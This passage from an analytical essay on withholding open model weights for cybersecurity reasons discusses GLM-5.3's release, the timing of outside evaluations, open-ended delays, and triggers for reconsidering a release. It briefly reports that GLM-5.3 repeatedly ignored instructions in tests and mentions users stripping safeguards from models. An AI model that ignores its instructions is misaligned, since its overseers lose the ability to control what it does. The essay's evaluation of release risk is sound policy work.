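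*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that during the hold, subscribers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's servers, and Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, Flash. A hold on a large model protects people only from the skills that the smaller one lacks. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model. This is a sensible use of a delay, but it would have helped more if it had started months before the weights came out.

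The most informative outside tests came too late to inform the decision to release the weights. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, almost three weeks after the release. Irregular's results appeared at the end of October. According to AsiaOne, GLM-5.3 completed some complex attacks and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions. CAISI had taken 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. At that speed, if Z.ai had given CAISI full access at the start of a four-week hold, it would have had an independent assessment before releasing the weights.

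### Delays that never end

A delay without a specific task has no natural end, because the worry that started it will still be there next month. Meta never released the weights of its large model Behemoth. According to RedMonk, Meta announced a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 with weights "coming soon", then announced a newer version before publishing them and said its weights would also come "soon". Meta may have good reasons for the delay, but users deciding whether to wait for those weights have no release date or condition to plan around.

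Even a company that takes its tasks seriously can keep renewing the delay endlessly. Suppose that, in the earlier example, six months pass and neither side has finished. Because the formula assumes constant rates, it gives the next six months the same 43% chance of success. The same would be true after another six months, so an honest manager could use the formula to justify one extension after another.

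A missed deadline is evidence that the defenders are slow. Suppose the developer initially thought the defenders' rate was equally likely to be 2.5 or 0.5, which gave a 27% chance of success in the first half-year. If that half-year passes with no protection in place, the probability of the slower rate rises to 73%, and the chance of success in the second half-year falls to 20%. Each missed deadline should make the developer less willing to grant another extension, unless the developer has changed something that will speed up the work.

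Commercial motives are harder to detect, because a developer that profits from hosted access may sincerely believe that each extra month is for safety. Outsiders can compare the delay with the developer's usual gap between launching a model and releasing its weights, since only the extra time needs a safety justification. They can also check whether the developer releases the weights soon after finishing the tasks the delay was meant for. If the hacking tests come back clean in March and the weights are still private in September, the developer was waiting for something other than the tests. It helps if someone who earns nothing from the hosted service judges whether each task is complete.

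The same suspicion applies to a short delay. A company that wants to win users before a rival's launch has an incentive to call two weeks of routine preparation a safety evaluation. Publishing the evaluation results, even in summary, would address the suspicion in both cases.

### End dates, extensions and reasons to look again

If a delay is only for tests, it should end before the break-even delay, which is 4.2 months in the running example when rivals take four months on average. A defender-first window can justify a later date if defenders are actually deploying protection, because the delay then reduces the harm as well as informing the decision. If the tasks finish early, the developer should decide early.

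The developer should make a decision by the end date, but it need not decide to publish. In the running example, release does more harm than good on average when the chance of danger is above 25%. If the tests have raised the estimate to 40%, the developer should keep the weights private and say so, instead of announcing another month of evaluation. It can then name the developments that would make it reconsider. This is more honest than a series of short delays, and it lets users stop waiting and choose another model.

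An extension should be for a specific unfinished task, with a new end date and evidence that the extra time will be enough. For example, if maintainers have fixed 70 of the 100 serious flaws and are fixing ten a week, that is a good reason for three more weeks. If they have fixed only five and ask for more time, it would be better to send them engineers or admit that the delay won't give them enough time to finish. One extension is a sensible limit unless something important has changed.

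Commey recommends that a release memorandum state what would reopen the decision, and suggests several events. They don't all point in the same direction.

| Event | What it changes | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A rival publishes a comparable model | Withholding prevents much less harm | Check that the rival's model matches the dangerous skill, then probably publish |
| Running costs fall sharply | More attackers could use the weights, but also more defenders | Recalculate both the harm and the benefit |
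| Users strip the safeguards from a similar model | The developer's own safeguards look weaker | Judge the release as though it had none |
| Defenders miss a promised date | The window is less likely to work | Fund the missing work or end the window |

The first check matters because a model can match another on one skill and trail it on others. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but was behind the leading models in long attacks. A developer that had withheld a model because it could carry out long attacks could have looked at GLM-5.3's exploit scores, concluded that the danger was already public, and released a considerably more dangerous model.

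A fall in running costs can weaken or strengthen the case for withholding a model's weights, depending on whether a public model already has similar capabilities. Suppose the best open model costs so much to run that only large criminal groups use it. If that cost falls by nine-tenths, many smaller groups can use it too, and withholding a similar model no longer keeps the capability from them. But if no public model has the capability, lower running costs mainly increase the number of people who could misuse the developer's weights if they were released, which is a reason to keep them private.

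Theft of the weights is also a reason to reconsider the delay. Once attackers have stolen them, the delay no longer holds those attackers back, though it may still hold back anyone they haven't shared the files with. A developer that learns of a theft should warn defenders at once and give as many of them as possible access to the model through its servers. Whether it should also publish the weights depends on how widely the stolen copy is likely to spread and how many opportunistic criminals still lack a copy.
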